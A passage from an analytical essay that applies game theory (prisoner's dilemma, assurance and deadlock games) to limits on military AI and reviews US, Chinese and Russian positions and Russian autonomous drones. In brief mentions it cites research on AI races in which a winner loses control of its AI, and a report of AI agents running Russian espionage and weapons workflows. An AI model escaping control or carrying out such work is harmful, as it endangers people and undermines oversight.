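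Governments also might not carry out a punishment as harsh as permanent breakdown. Under tit for tat, the rule Axelrod made famous, a state copies its rival's last observed move, so it returns to restraint once its rival does. This rule is safer when mistakes are common, but it deters cheating less. With the same payoffs and d = 0.8, a state that could cheat once, accept one round of punishment and return to the agreement would do so unless the chance of detection was at least 0.83.

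Rivals who expect war soon have a low d, because d reflects the chance that the relationship will be cut short as well as plain impatience. A state might give next year a weight of 0.95 if peace were certain. With a 10 per cent chance of war each year, that weight drops to about 0.86 and the required q is 0.17. With a 40 per cent chance, the required q is about 0.75, and above roughly 47 per cent no inspection system would be good enough. These figures treat war only as the end of the game. If the forbidden weapon would help to win that war, the temptation to build it is greater still.

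The Russian threat that makes Brekelmans want common rules also makes them harder to keep. Agreements on weapons that matter in battle are more likely to succeed when rivals expect a long peace than when they are preparing to fight within a few years.

Downs and colleagues suggest that if a state can respond to its opponent within a week, the contest should be modelled as a game with weekly rounds. Frequent checks help because they leave a cheating state less time to profit. A yearly weight of 0.6 is about the same as a quarterly weight of 0.88, and the detection chance needed is then about 0.14 per quarter, or 44 per cent over the year, compared with 67 per cent for a single yearly check. The calculation assumes that a quarter of cheating brings a quarter of the yearly gain, which may not be true of software. If an army can install a forbidden function in an afternoon and win a battle with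 it the next day, most of the gain comes at once.

The condition does not include S, the payoff for holding back alone. It tests whether an agreement survives once both sides are keeping it, and S matters earlier, when a state decides whether to trust its rival. Brekelmans's worry about being the only one to accept limits is therefore mainly an obstacle to starting an agreement. Jervis recommends splitting one large bargain into a series of small ones, so that each side can see whether the other has kept its part before risking much.

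Even when the condition holds, the rivals may not cooperate. If each state expects the other to race forever, both will keep racing. Oye adds two practical requirements. First, the payoffs must stay roughly the same from round to round, so the repeated game fits arms spending better than a surprise attack that could settle the contest. Second, governments must be able to change course when their rival does, but arms suppliers and defence planners tend to resist cancelling weapons, even in response to a rival's move.

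### Rivals who misjudge each other

Two governments can both prefer restraint and still race because each thinks the other would take advantage of it. The psychologist Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, called this a perceptual dilemma and argued that it described the nuclear arms race better than the prisoner's dilemma. He used survey data from the United States Senate and from people standing in for the Soviet political elite, and reviewed both governments' public declarations.

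Suppose each side really has the assurance ranking, with 5 for joint restraint and 3 for racing alone, but wrongly believes the other has 3 for joint restraint and 5 for racing alone. Each then expects the other to race whatever happens, and races too, because racing would give it 1 and restraint would give it 0. When each sees the other racing, it takes this as proof that its belief was right.

The evidence about the Soviet side is weaker. Stand-ins can misjudge the leaders they represent, and a government that planned to exploit its rival would be unlikely to say so publicly. The idea still matters for military AI, because the ranking Brekelmans attributes to Russia and China is his belief about their preferences.

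Jervis gives an example of how such beliefs take hold. When the United States Senate considered the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation that claimed the treaty was directed against it should remember the biblical line about the guilty who flee when no man pursues. He was so sure of America's peaceful intentions that he took a Soviet objection as evidence of guilt. Jervis also warns of the opposite mistake. In the 1930s, British leaders treated Hitler as an insecure ruler with limited grievances, and their attempts to reassure him helped destroy Europe.

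To test which mistake it is making, a state must take some risk. If it holds back first on something small, a rival with the assurance ranking will follow, but a rival in a true prisoner's dilemma will take advantage unless it fears losing future cooperation. A later experiment, Plous (1987), also titled *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, compared a strategy that matched the other player's moves with one that first cooperated unconditionally and then matched. Opening with disarmament initiatives drew more cooperation in a perceptual dilemma than in a prisoner's dilemma. Laboratory players do not risk losing a war, so the result supports only small first steps.

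Words are a poor substitute for such steps, because a state that planned to cheat would say the same things. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) analyses the problem as a signalling game, a model in which one side has to reveal something about itself through its actions. State A is developing powerful AI and may gain a decisive advantage over state B. A wants B to believe that it would not use the advantage to override B's sovereignty, since B might otherwise start a war to stop A. Earlier models of this kind dealt with how a state shows that it is willing to fight rather than willing to hold back.

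A state can also signal its intentions through the weapons it buys, if others can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Jervis described four possible worlds, depending on whether states can make that distinction and whether attack or defence has the advantage. In the worst, attack has the advantage and nobody can tell the weapons apart, so peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors and every state has a reason to strike first. In the safest, defence has the advantage and the weapons are distinguishable, so peaceful states can protect themselves without alarming anyone. Jervis thought that most of history came closest to a world where defence has the advantage but the weapons look alike.

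Defensive and offensive military AI are probably hard to tell apart. Software that guides an interceptor towards an incoming drone has much in common with software that guides an attack drone towards a truck. A rival that sees the Dutch buying "autonomy" for air defence cannot easily judge what else they could do with it.

Buying only defences does not necessarily slow an arms race either. Downs and colleagues imagine a state whose defences make each of its opponent's weapons about 10 per cent less effective. The opponent might build fewer weapons because each now gives less for the money, or more because it needs more of them to reach the same goal. Its choice depends on how strongly its demand for weapons responds to the higher effective price.

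### What the papers on AI races add

Most recent game theory about AI deals with a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in all areas. Several authors reject the prisoner's dilemma as a model of this race. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls it a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game, because the dangers of racing give both sides reason to prefer restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each race or pause, and works out how bad the outcomes must be before pausing is in a state's own interest.

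*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, gives the simplest version of the argument. Let W be the gain from winning the race, D the harm if the winner loses control of its AI, and p the chance of that happening. If neither side builds the system, both get 0. A state that builds it alone can expect (1 − p)W − pD, which is negative when p is greater than W / (W + D). Above that threshold, the race is an assurance game. If disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, the threshold is a 10 per cent chance of disaster. Below it, the author accepts that the race is a prisoner's dilemma.

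The same formula gives a rough test for military AI, with accidental escalation replacing lost control. For software that could help to start a nuclear war, D is enormous. If it were 999 times W, a risk of 0.1 per cent would be enough to make restraint the best outcome for each side. D is small for a state launching a drone that might mistake a family car for a military vehicle, because the people in the car bear most of the harm. That state may well be in a prisoner's dilemma, however bad the harm is morally. The case against calling superintelligence a prisoner's dilemma therefore also applies to military AI that endangers its own users, but much less to other military AI.

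A shared danger does not make restraint safe for a state that expects its rival to race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows this by comparing the AI race with a nuclear standoff. In the standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than (I + (1 − π)D) / π, where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation and I is a loss the attacker suffers either way. With π at 0.5 and I at 1, raising D from 100 to 1,000 raises the required prize from 102 to 1,002, so the fear of destruction restrains the attacker. In the paper's AI race, the required prize does not depend on D, because one player's waiting does not reduce the chance of catastrophe. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes the result for general readers: states accept the danger as part of competing and race anyway.

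This is compatible with the forum post, despite the apparent contradiction. In the post's model, too, a state that is certain its rival will build faces pD whether it races or not. The possible disaster therefore no longer affects its choice, and racing at least gives it a chance to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes what happens in an assurance game once trust is gone. The outcome depends on what a state believes about its rival, not on the size of the danger.

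*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calls the AI arms race a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, a state's security equals its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures how intense the rivalry is. A state that slows down to make its AI safer loses security if its rival doesn't, so both cut safety to the minimum.

Whether this is a prisoner's dilemma depends on ψ. Let capability be 1 for a state that races and 0 for one that holds back. A state's payoff is then 1 if it races alone, 0 if both hold back, 1 − ψ if both race, and −ψ if it holds back alone. Racing is always the better choice, but both sides prefer joint restraint to a joint race only if ψ is greater than 1, meaning each minds its rival's progress more than it values its own. If ψ is below 1, the security formula on its own gives deadlock, where both prefer a joint race. The paper can still treat the race as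 a shared loss because it also counts the risk that AI escapes control, which the formula leaves out. Anyone who uses such a model for military AI has to show that the common danger is large enough and that governments take it into account.

### Where a two-player table misleads

A table with two players and one choice leaves out a good deal of what a Dutch defence minister has to deal with.

Far more than two states are involved, and Oye argues that cooperation becomes harder as their number rises. Suppose a limit works only if every party keeps it, and each has a 95 per cent chance of doing so, independently of the others. The chance that all comply is about 90 per cent with two states, but about 10 per cent with the 45 that endorsed the Pathways to Action. Few limits are that fragile, since a breach by a state without much AI would hardly matter. The kind of game can also change. *The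 Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) cites work in which a single formula for many players gives a prisoner's dilemma, chicken or a trust dilemma, depending on the values put into it. Smaller groups are easier to manage, but Oye notes that they bring smaller gains.

The Netherlands is also too small to change Russia's calculation much by itself. Suppose Russia gets 5 for breaking an agreement and 3 for keeping it. If all of NATO responded to a breach by racing, Russia's payoff might drop to 1, and with d = 0.8, a detection chance of 0.25 would deter Russia. If only the Dutch responded, the payoff might drop only to 2.9. The formula then gives a required detection chance of 5, which is impossible, since no probability exceeds 1. The Dutch can offer Russia restraint and threaten to withdraw it, but neither matters much unless their allies do the same.

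The allies, however, have their own rankings. Jervis notes that a state may welcome the growing strength of a country it regards as a friend, as Britain and France each did after Hitler's rise. American military AI can make the Dutch feel safer, even if they hold back themselves, while the same programmes look threatening to China and Russia. If the United States races whatever its European allies do, Russia and China cannot obtain Western restraint by offering their own. A scholar at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (Tsinghua CISS) argues that China and the United States are caught in a security dilemma and must break out of it before they can govern military AI together. On that view, a Dutch agreement with Russia would depend partly on the rivalry between China and the United States, over which the Dutch have little influence.

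The last problem is that "limits" covers many separate choices. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how language models behave in game-theoretic situations, matches capability races with the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship with chicken, adopting safe practices with the stag hunt, and setting standards with coordination games, where players mainly need to make the same choice. One of its prisoner's dilemmas features the defence minister of a mid-sized state negotiating with a rival over autonomous weapons. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate and Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limit. But the designers wrote the payoffs into the story and made the limit "verifiable", so the scenario cannot show what real ministers face.

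The limits discussed in A Coruña and The Hague fall under different games when sorted this way. The table gives a plausible reading for a state in the Dutch position, but other governments may rank the outcomes differently. It includes harmony, Oye's term for a situation in which neither side gains by defecting.

| Limit | Likely game | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testing software before use | Harmony | The army fights better with reliable software, whatever the rival does |
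| A common procedure for crisis calls | Coordination | Both sides mainly need the same procedure |
| Human control over nuclear launch | Assurance game | A mistake could destroy the state that made it |
| Human approval for every strike by a jammed drone | Prisoner's dilemma | Each side gains in battle by dropping the rule |
| A ban on decision support systems | Deadlock | The Dutch government considers them an operational necessity |

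Brekelmans's phrase fits the fourth row well. It is too pessimistic for the first three rows, and a government that believed it might give up on agreements it could have reached. The last row is a case where the phrase is too optimistic, because it implies a shared wish for limits that doesn't exist.

A limit can also move from one row to another. Uppsala University (2026) published a warning in September that armies may soon build autonomous systems so deeply into their doctrine that no state could accept limits on them. States would then prefer an open race to joint restraint, and a prisoner's dilemma would turn into deadlock. This gives Brekelmans a better reason for urgency than the speed of Russia and China alone, because each year of delay could leave fewer limits worth negotiating.

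The Uppsala paper concludes that serious states should form a coalition now instead of waiting for every government in the UN talks to agree. A coalition can progress quickly on testing and crisis procedures, because its members gain from these even if other states don't join. But in the case of the jammed drone, its members would be showing restraint while Russia did not, which is the outcome Brekelmans wanted to avoid.

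## Finding out what the United States, China and Russia want

The United States, China and Russia have not published how they rank the four outcomes. Outsiders have to infer the rankings from these countries' strategies, votes and explanations, and much of that evidence fits more than one game.

A government's refusal to sign the Pathways to Action does not show that it would turn down verified limits on all sides, because signing would not have bound Russia or let anyone inspect anyone else. Refusing is also a little odd in a true prisoner's dilemma, since a state that meant to cheat could have signed, carried on as before and hoped that its rivals would slow down. A state that refuses probably either expects signing to put it at a disadvantage, perhaps because its own courts, voters or allies would hold it to its word, or objects to the forum.

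An order to subordinates that comes with deadlines and money is better evidence of what a government wants than a promise of restraint, because people act on the order. An awkward admission is also stronger evidence than a boast.

### The votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly first took up military AI in 2024, after the hosts of the Seoul summit proposed a resolution. It adopted the proposal as Resolution 79/239 on 24 December. According to the UN disarmament office's page *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, the resolution affirms that international law applies at every stage of an AI system's life. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* reports that a large majority, including the United States, voted for it. The secretary-general then collected states' views in a report, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain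 and its implications for international peace* (2025).

The Assembly voted on three related texts in December 2025. The counts are in the order for, against, abstaining.

| Resolution | Main request | Vote | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80/58, military AI | Informal exchanges between states in Geneva | 167–5–5 | against | against | neither against nor abstaining |
| 80/23, AI in nuclear command | Human control and oversight of nuclear command systems | 118–9–44 | against | against | not against |
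| Lethal autonomous weapons | Completion of the experts' draft, with a view to negotiations | 164–6–7 | against | against | abstaining |

These figures come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The First Committee, which handles disarmament, had already approved the first two on 6 November, by 166–5–5 and 115–8–44, according to Klare (2025), *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Israel, North Korea and Burundi joined the United States and Russia in opposing 80/58.

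A government could vote against 80/23 without wanting machines to launch nuclear weapons. France and the United Kingdom also voted against it, and Just Security notes that no state with nuclear weapons supported the proposal. The United States had endorsed a text in Seoul a year earlier with a paragraph on keeping humans in control of nuclear decisions. Nuclear powers may have disliked the resolution's wording, "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", or objected to the Assembly making any demands about their arsenals.

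The vote on 80/58 is more informative because the resolution requires so little. It bans nothing and sets up no permanent body. A government that opposes three days of informal talks either expects them to lead to something worse or does not want the subject discussed.

### The United States: a race it expects to win

On 9 January 2026, less than four weeks before the A Coruña summit, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth sent his senior commanders and officials a memorandum on AI strategy. (The Trump administration calls his ministry the Department of War.) He called military AI "a race for the foreseeable future" and concluded that "speed wins" (Department of War, 2026). He repeated the phrase in a speech at the rocket company SpaceX, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

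Hegseth ordered that the newest commercial models be available to his forces within 30 days of their public release. He also set up seven projects, each due to give a first demonstration within six months. One of them, Agent Network, develops AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it). Another, Open Arsenal, is meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review.

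Hegseth also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which usually means how far an AI system does what its makers or users intend, and he gave no estimate of either risk. In terms of the AI race models, he judged the danger to his own side too small to make restraint the better choice, which rules out an assurance game for most uses.

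His treatment of testing is ambiguous. He told the department to eliminate "blockers" to data sharing, contracting, and "test and evaluation and certification", among other things. That could mean removing whatever slows the tests down, but the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he saw testing itself as one of the obstacles. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not in statute.

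The 30-day deadline creates the same conflict between testing and speed as Tuinman's three-week updates. An army that believes it is in a race may prefer the newer model to the better-tested one, so self-interest alone may not ensure proper testing.

The heading on responsible AI contrasts "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism". In the text under that heading, Hegseth ordered the department to use models free of company usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, and to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts within 180 days. The department must therefore still follow the laws of war when it uses AI, but few other limits apply.

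Like Nicholson in his railway memorandum of 1903, Hegseth never considered the case in which both sides hold back. That omission is weak evidence of what the United States wants, because he was instructing his own department and not planning a negotiation. His stated aim of building on an existing American lead and achieving "dominance" is better evidence, because limits on both sides would put that at risk.

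American diplomats gave different reasons at the UN. The United States' *Explanation of vote* describes Resolution 80/58 as a step towards "centralized control over a critical technology" and towards a global regime that would also constrain American soldiers. It calls the United States the "gold standard" for the use of AI, citing the country's early policy on autonomy in weapons and its ethical principles for military AI. It also welcomes discussion of the subject outside the UN.

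The United States' dislike of the UN seems genuine. In February 2026 it also objected strongly to a UN scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The panel will assess AI's economic and social effects, so a wish to protect military options hardly explains the objection.

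But dislike of the UN cannot be the whole explanation, because the administration also withdrew from work outside it. The United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the 2023 summit in The Hague. States held a plenary meeting and set up working groups under it, but the process stopped after the change of administration in 2025, according to Just Security. The United States also did not sign the REAIM text in A Coruña, although the text is not binding and REAIM is outside the UN. As for the "gold standard", Hegseth has ordered officials to bring all the department's existing AI guidance into line with his memorandum.

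The American record on broad limits since 2025 fits deadlock better than a prisoner's dilemma. A government that believes it is ahead, expects to stay ahead and thinks that rules mainly slow it down has little to gain from a joint slowdown. This judgement applies to the administration rather than the country, since the United States had the same rivals but a new president when it went from supporting a resolution on military AI in 2024 to opposing a similar one in 2025. An American offer to give up a useful capability if China verifiably did the same would be strong evidence against deadlock, as would reviving the Political Declaration with real obligations.

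### China: against an arms race, and catching up

Li Chijiang, a deputy head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, led China's delegation in A Coruña. According to the ministry's account, translated in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, he called on all countries to abandon the "obsession with absolute military advantage" and to ensure that weapon systems always remain under human control. He wanted the UN to have a role and rules to be based on broad consensus. He said China would not enter an AI arms race but would advance "military intelligentization", the Chinese term for bringing AI into the armed forces.

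Taken literally, Li's words describe an assurance game, but they don't commit China to anything. China has voted more cautiously than Li spoke. It did not oppose the talks on military AI, but it abstained on the resolution about autonomous weapons, the systems for which human control matters most.

China's explanations for staying out of REAIM texts have also changed. In 2024 it objected mainly to the Seoul text's wording on human involvement in decisions about nuclear weapons, according to Just Security. The Pathways to Action does not mention nuclear weapons, but China still did not sign it. Either China already had other objections in 2024 or it found a new one in the later text.

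In a commentary after the summit, Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily, the newspaper of the city's Communist Party committee, offered a fuller explanation of why the United States stayed out. His views are not an official position. According to Geopolitechs's summary, Jin thought the United States wanted to protect its lead, avoid writing rules with countries such as China, and keep its intentions on autonomous weapons ambiguous. Hegseth's memorandum supports the first of these reasons.

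Jin explained China's refusal partly with the usual complaints about vague principles and Western dominance, but also wrote that China is catching up rapidly in military AI and needs room to develop and deploy it without unreasonable rules. This is hard to reconcile with Li's promise to stay out of an arms race, so Jin's account is probably closer to what at least some Chinese officials think.

A country that is catching up may dislike limits that look fair. Suppose the United States has 10 units of military AI capability and China has 6. A freeze preserves the gap of 4, whereas a cap of 6 on both removes it. If each side cares only about the gap, no limit can benefit both, because one side's gain is the other's loss. Now suppose the Americans expect a race to widen the gap to 6, while the Chinese expect it to close the gap completely. Both then prefer racing to a freeze, which game theorists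 call deadlock, although at least one of them is wrong about how the race would end. They have something to bargain over only if racing also has consequences that both want to avoid, such as wasted money or an accidental war.

Jin did name such a shared problem. Military AI involves secrets that make rules very hard to verify, and countries worry that adversaries will "free-ride" or break their commitments, which Jin called a classic prisoner's dilemma. A Beijing newspaper thus explained the refusals with the same phrase Brekelmans had used at the summit. Jin and Brekelmans both described the fear of being exploited, and neither said that their own side would exploit a rival that held back. If both were being honest, Plous's perceptual dilemma would describe the situation better than the prisoner's dilemma.

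China's record fits deadlock on limits that would lock in the present order. For limits that would also hold back the United States, the evidence doesn't show whether China faces a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. China could settle the question by letting others verify a limit on its own forces, or by voting to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. If it caught up with the United States and still refused every specific rule, its need for room to catch up would look like an excuse.

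### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States and China talked about AI in 2026, though most of what they agreed on concerns crises and accidents. They held a dialogue on AI in September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). At the White House on 24 September, Xi Jinping urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, 2026, *‘Under human control’*). According to China's account of the talks, Xi proposed that the two sides continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*).

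Two days later both governments announced that they would set up a channel for incidents involving AI and hold another dialogue in November, and that their armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House called the planned meeting a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI in general.

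Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. On 20 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him giving two versions of the agreement, one requiring humans to take part in "any military decisions" and the other barring AI from acting autonomously in "major military actions".

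The "any" version would cover a drone choosing a truck to attack, while the "major" version might cover only the decision to start an operation, after which software could select thousands of targets. A person who approves a campaign is also "involved" in it, so the narrower version would place almost no limits on Hegseth's Agent Network. Eight days after Bessent spoke, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

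Even the narrower version is useful evidence, because it distinguishes between two things the powers may want. Neither leader gains from software that starts a war without him. If both prefer to keep that decision whatever the other does, they are not in a prisoner's dilemma and the agreement needs no enforcement. If either would hand it to a machine only out of fear that the other had done so first, they are in an assurance game, which is not a prisoner's dilemma either. The crisis channel and repeated assurances could then help.

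Bessent also made clear that the competition would continue. He said American companies had to keep their technological lead, and the Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips earlier that week. A published text in both languages, with a definition of "major", would make the agreement much more credible. A signed memorandum on crisis communications that officers used during an incident would be better still. If either country automated the decision to retaliate, the assurance-game interpretation would no longer hold.

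### Russia: opposed to binding rules

The Dutch hosts did not invite Russia to the first REAIM summit, so its absence there does not show that it rejected the text. Russia was also absent from the summit in A Coruña, though, and in 2025 it voted against all three UN resolutions on military AI and autonomous weapons.

The talks set up by Resolution 80/58 took place in Geneva in June 2026. The United States did not attend. Russia did, and Klare (2026) reported in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that its representative was "adamantly opposed to any binding measures". Both governments had voted against holding the talks, but the United States explained its vote mainly as an objection to who makes the rules, while Russia rejected any binding rules.

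Russia does use the UN when it can choose the subject. In November 2026 a General Assembly committee voted 79 to 57 to approve a Russian draft on AI governance, co-sponsored by Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). Kommersant counted 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing the UN, gave 47. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy representative at the UN, presented the draft as support for countries that want a digital future without dictates from a few states and corporations. The text includes a promise to respect human rights throughout the life of an AI system, but it does not cover military uses.

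Russia fits deadlock most closely of the three powers. It has rejected binding limits on military AI without saying which conditions would make them acceptable. The UN as a forum is not the obstacle, since Russia has taken part in discussions and written its own text. Russia is also using AI in a war, so giving up a working weapon would put it at an immediate disadvantage.

Russia might instead want limits on everyone but oppose binding rules just as firmly because it is certain that NATO would cheat. To find out which is true, other states would have to offer Russia a specific, verifiable limit that also restricted Ukraine and NATO. A refusal would be evidence of deadlock, and a serious counter-proposal would be evidence against it. Russia's behaviour after a ceasefire would also be informative, since restraint would then be less of an immediate military disadvantage.

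Brekelmans may be right about how Russia will behave but wrong to call the situation a prisoner's dilemma. If the game with Russia is deadlock instead, the Netherlands would do better to seek limits that help it even if Russia never joins.

### Why other states held back in A Coruña

Most of the governments that did not sign on the day were neither great powers nor adversaries of the Netherlands. The reasons Reuters reported were strain between Washington and its European allies and, according to Yasmin Afina, unease about more concrete policies.

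Horowitz and Kahn give the first reason in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*. The Trump administration had unsettled its relations with other countries, especially its NATO partners. Governments unsure where they would stand with Washington, or to a lesser extent Beijing, found it hard to sign principles that either might oppose. Both powers had also sent much smaller delegations than they did to Seoul, so other governments had little idea how the two would react.

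The diplomatic explanation is incomplete, because 167 states had voted for Resolution 80/58 two months earlier even though the United States opposed it. Some relations may have worsened in between, but the commitments also differ. Voting for three days of talks commits a government to almost nothing, whereas endorsing the Pathways to Action means accepting, at least in principle, that its army should keep audit trails, review AI-enabled weapons and report incidents. Afina's explanation therefore deserves at least as much weight as the diplomatic one.

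Jin found the principles too vague to be worth signing, while the states Afina described found the policies too concrete. More detail might have met China's stated objection, but it would probably have lost other signatures.

Timing may also have mattered. Ministers were due to finalise the document on the second day of the summit, and ten more states had joined by the time Spain published its list of 45. Some of the ten may have been waiting for approval from home.

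Poland may have had deeper doubts, since it did not sign and had also abstained in a December vote on autonomous weapons, when the three Baltic states neither abstained nor voted against. A country on Russia's border may well fear limiting itself, as Brekelmans suggested. But a government that did not sign because it wanted to avoid annoying Washington, or because its army had no system for reporting incidents, was not in a prisoner's dilemma with Russia or China, so the low number of signatures should not count as evidence of one.

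## Checking how fast Russia and China are moving

Brekelmans also said in A Coruña that "Russia and China are moving very fast." Reuters did not report any evidence for this claim, though both of his conclusions depend on it. Evidence of speed would also not prove that either country is ahead, though the claim is easily read that way. A country that starts far behind can move faster than everyone else and still be behind.

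### What would count as evidence

An analyst needs at least two observations of the same thing to measure speed. A captured drone shows what Russia could build at the time, but the analyst needs another captured some months later to see how quickly the design is changing. Most public evidence on military AI covers only one date, and its quality varies a lot.

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
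|---|---|---|
| Wreckage and combat reports | A weapon is in use, and what is inside it | It exists only where there is fighting, and the enemy usually collects it |
| Launch and production counts | Scale | Targets for future years get mixed up with actual output |
| Contract awards | An army chose a supplier | The product may arrive late or not work |
| Requests for proposals | What an army wants | Nobody may be able to supply it |
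| Doctrine and speeches | The intended direction | They cost little to write |
| Budgets | Overall effort | They rarely list AI separately |
| Parades and trade fairs | At least a model exists | It may never have worked |

Russia is fighting a war and China is not, so the strongest kind of evidence, which comes from combat, exists only for Russia. Drone numbers also require careful interpretation, since a country could buy a million remotely piloted drones without using any AI.

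### Russia: what the wreckage contains

The fullest public study of Russia is Bondar's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026), published by the American think tank CSIS. She compared interviews with Ukrainian soldiers to Russian policy documents and more than 150 Russian Telegram channels.

Her most important case is the V2U, a winged attack drone with a warhead of up to 3 kilograms and a range of 40 to 60 kilometres. The V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 carried mobile phone modems. One wreck had a SIM card from a Ukrainian operator, according to Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone*. Those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other means of communication. In about four months, Russia had removed the link to the drone's operator, which was the signal Ukraine could jam. This is the best direct public measure of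 how fast Russia is moving.

The drone navigates with a camera and a laser altimeter, and a small Nvidia computer on board reportedly runs YOLOv5, a free object-detection program from 2020. Russia therefore needed only a way to put existing software into a cheap aircraft.

It is less clear how well the V2U tells targets apart. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine's best weapons*, it searches for objects that match stored pictures of tanks, rocket launchers and air defences. Bondar describes a cruder system that picks out vehicles, buildings and human activity by contrast, shape and movement. If she is right, the drone may be unable to tell an army truck from an ambulance.

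Bondar reports that in May 2025, seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. She takes this as a sign that the drones chose their targets and decided as a group. But the V2Us recovered one or two months later still had modems, so an operator could have been involved. The later version without a modem is stronger evidence of an autonomous weapon. She concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded one, which seems right.

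She is also cautious about swarming. The V2Us have distinctive wing markings and fly in groups of six or seven at different heights, so they may recognise one another by sight, but she calls this an inference. Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* describes duels between Russian swarms and Ukrainian interceptors in which humans only observe, a much stronger claim that the wreckage does not establish.

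Kryzhanivska (2026) reported in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that use an autonomous guidance system. She wrote that Russia had begun developing such systems in 2023 and that some of its designs can now find, select and strike targets without an operator. Her account doesn't establish that the drones over Kyiv attacked this way, since "guidance" may only mean that they navigated without satellites. She also reported analysts' warning that Russia was using recent daytime attacks to train and calibrate autonomous systems for later attacks.

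### Russian scale, and the chips behind it

The Molniya matters more for how many are built. Volunteers first made this foam and plywood drone in garages, and reports of its use in combat began in May 2024. The Russian government then paid for mass production under a company called Sudoplatov. The Molniya is not an autonomous weapon in the usual sense, because an operator picks the target. If jamming cuts the link, a simple vision system keeps the drone on course to that target.

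Bondar cites reports of about 2,200 Molniya-2 launches in September 2025, compared with 400 of the older and more sophisticated Lancet. A Molniya costs between $300 and $5,000 depending on its equipment, and a Lancet about $50,000. Even at the top price, the 2,200 Molniyas would have cost around $11 million, compared with $20 million for the 400 Lancets. All the mass-produced versions have basic AI as standard. Russia went from the first reported use to about 2,200 launches a month in 16 months.

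Russia also reorganised its forces to use such weapons. In August 2024 the defence ministry set up Rubicon, a combat unit and training centre that sends its operators to teach at the front. Ukrainian units noticed abrupt changes in Russian tactics, including more attacks on the antennas and supply lines that Ukrainian drone crews relied on. A separate branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, followed in 2025. Bondar thinks training has mattered more than hardware. This is good evidence that the Russian army learns fast, though much of what Rubicon teaches is drone flying that involves little AI.

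The hardware comes largely from abroad. In a Ukrainian military intelligence database of parts recovered from Russian weapons, Bondar found 705 drone parts that could support AI. American companies made 69 per cent of the memory, 57 per cent of the processors and 38 per cent of the sensors. Chinese companies made less than 9 per cent of the total, although Western chips now reach Russia mainly through China and Hong Kong.

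Dutch companies had made about 8 per cent of the processors and almost 14 per cent of the sensors. That comes to at least 50 of the 705 parts, compared with at most 63 from China. These are ordinary commercial electronics, and nothing suggests that the makers meant Russia to have them, but they contribute a little to the Russian speed that worried Brekelmans.

Many of the processors counted could run AI software but may not have done so. Recovered drones are the ones that crashed, failed to explode or were otherwise stopped, so the counts may under-represent the most successful models. The result also depends on which parts one counts. Militarnyi found that most of the V2U's components were Chinese, even though its main processor was American.

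Russia is much weaker in AI research. According to Stanford figures cited by Frontliner, American organisations produced 40 "notable" AI models in 2024, Chinese ones 15 and European ones 3, and Russia did not appear. It adapts open models from abroad instead, such as Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek. A country can use AI agents without being able to build the underlying model. Russian operators have handed entire espionage and weapons workflows to such agents, according to an Anthropic report described by Poda (2026) in *How AI is fighting in the war in Ukraine*.

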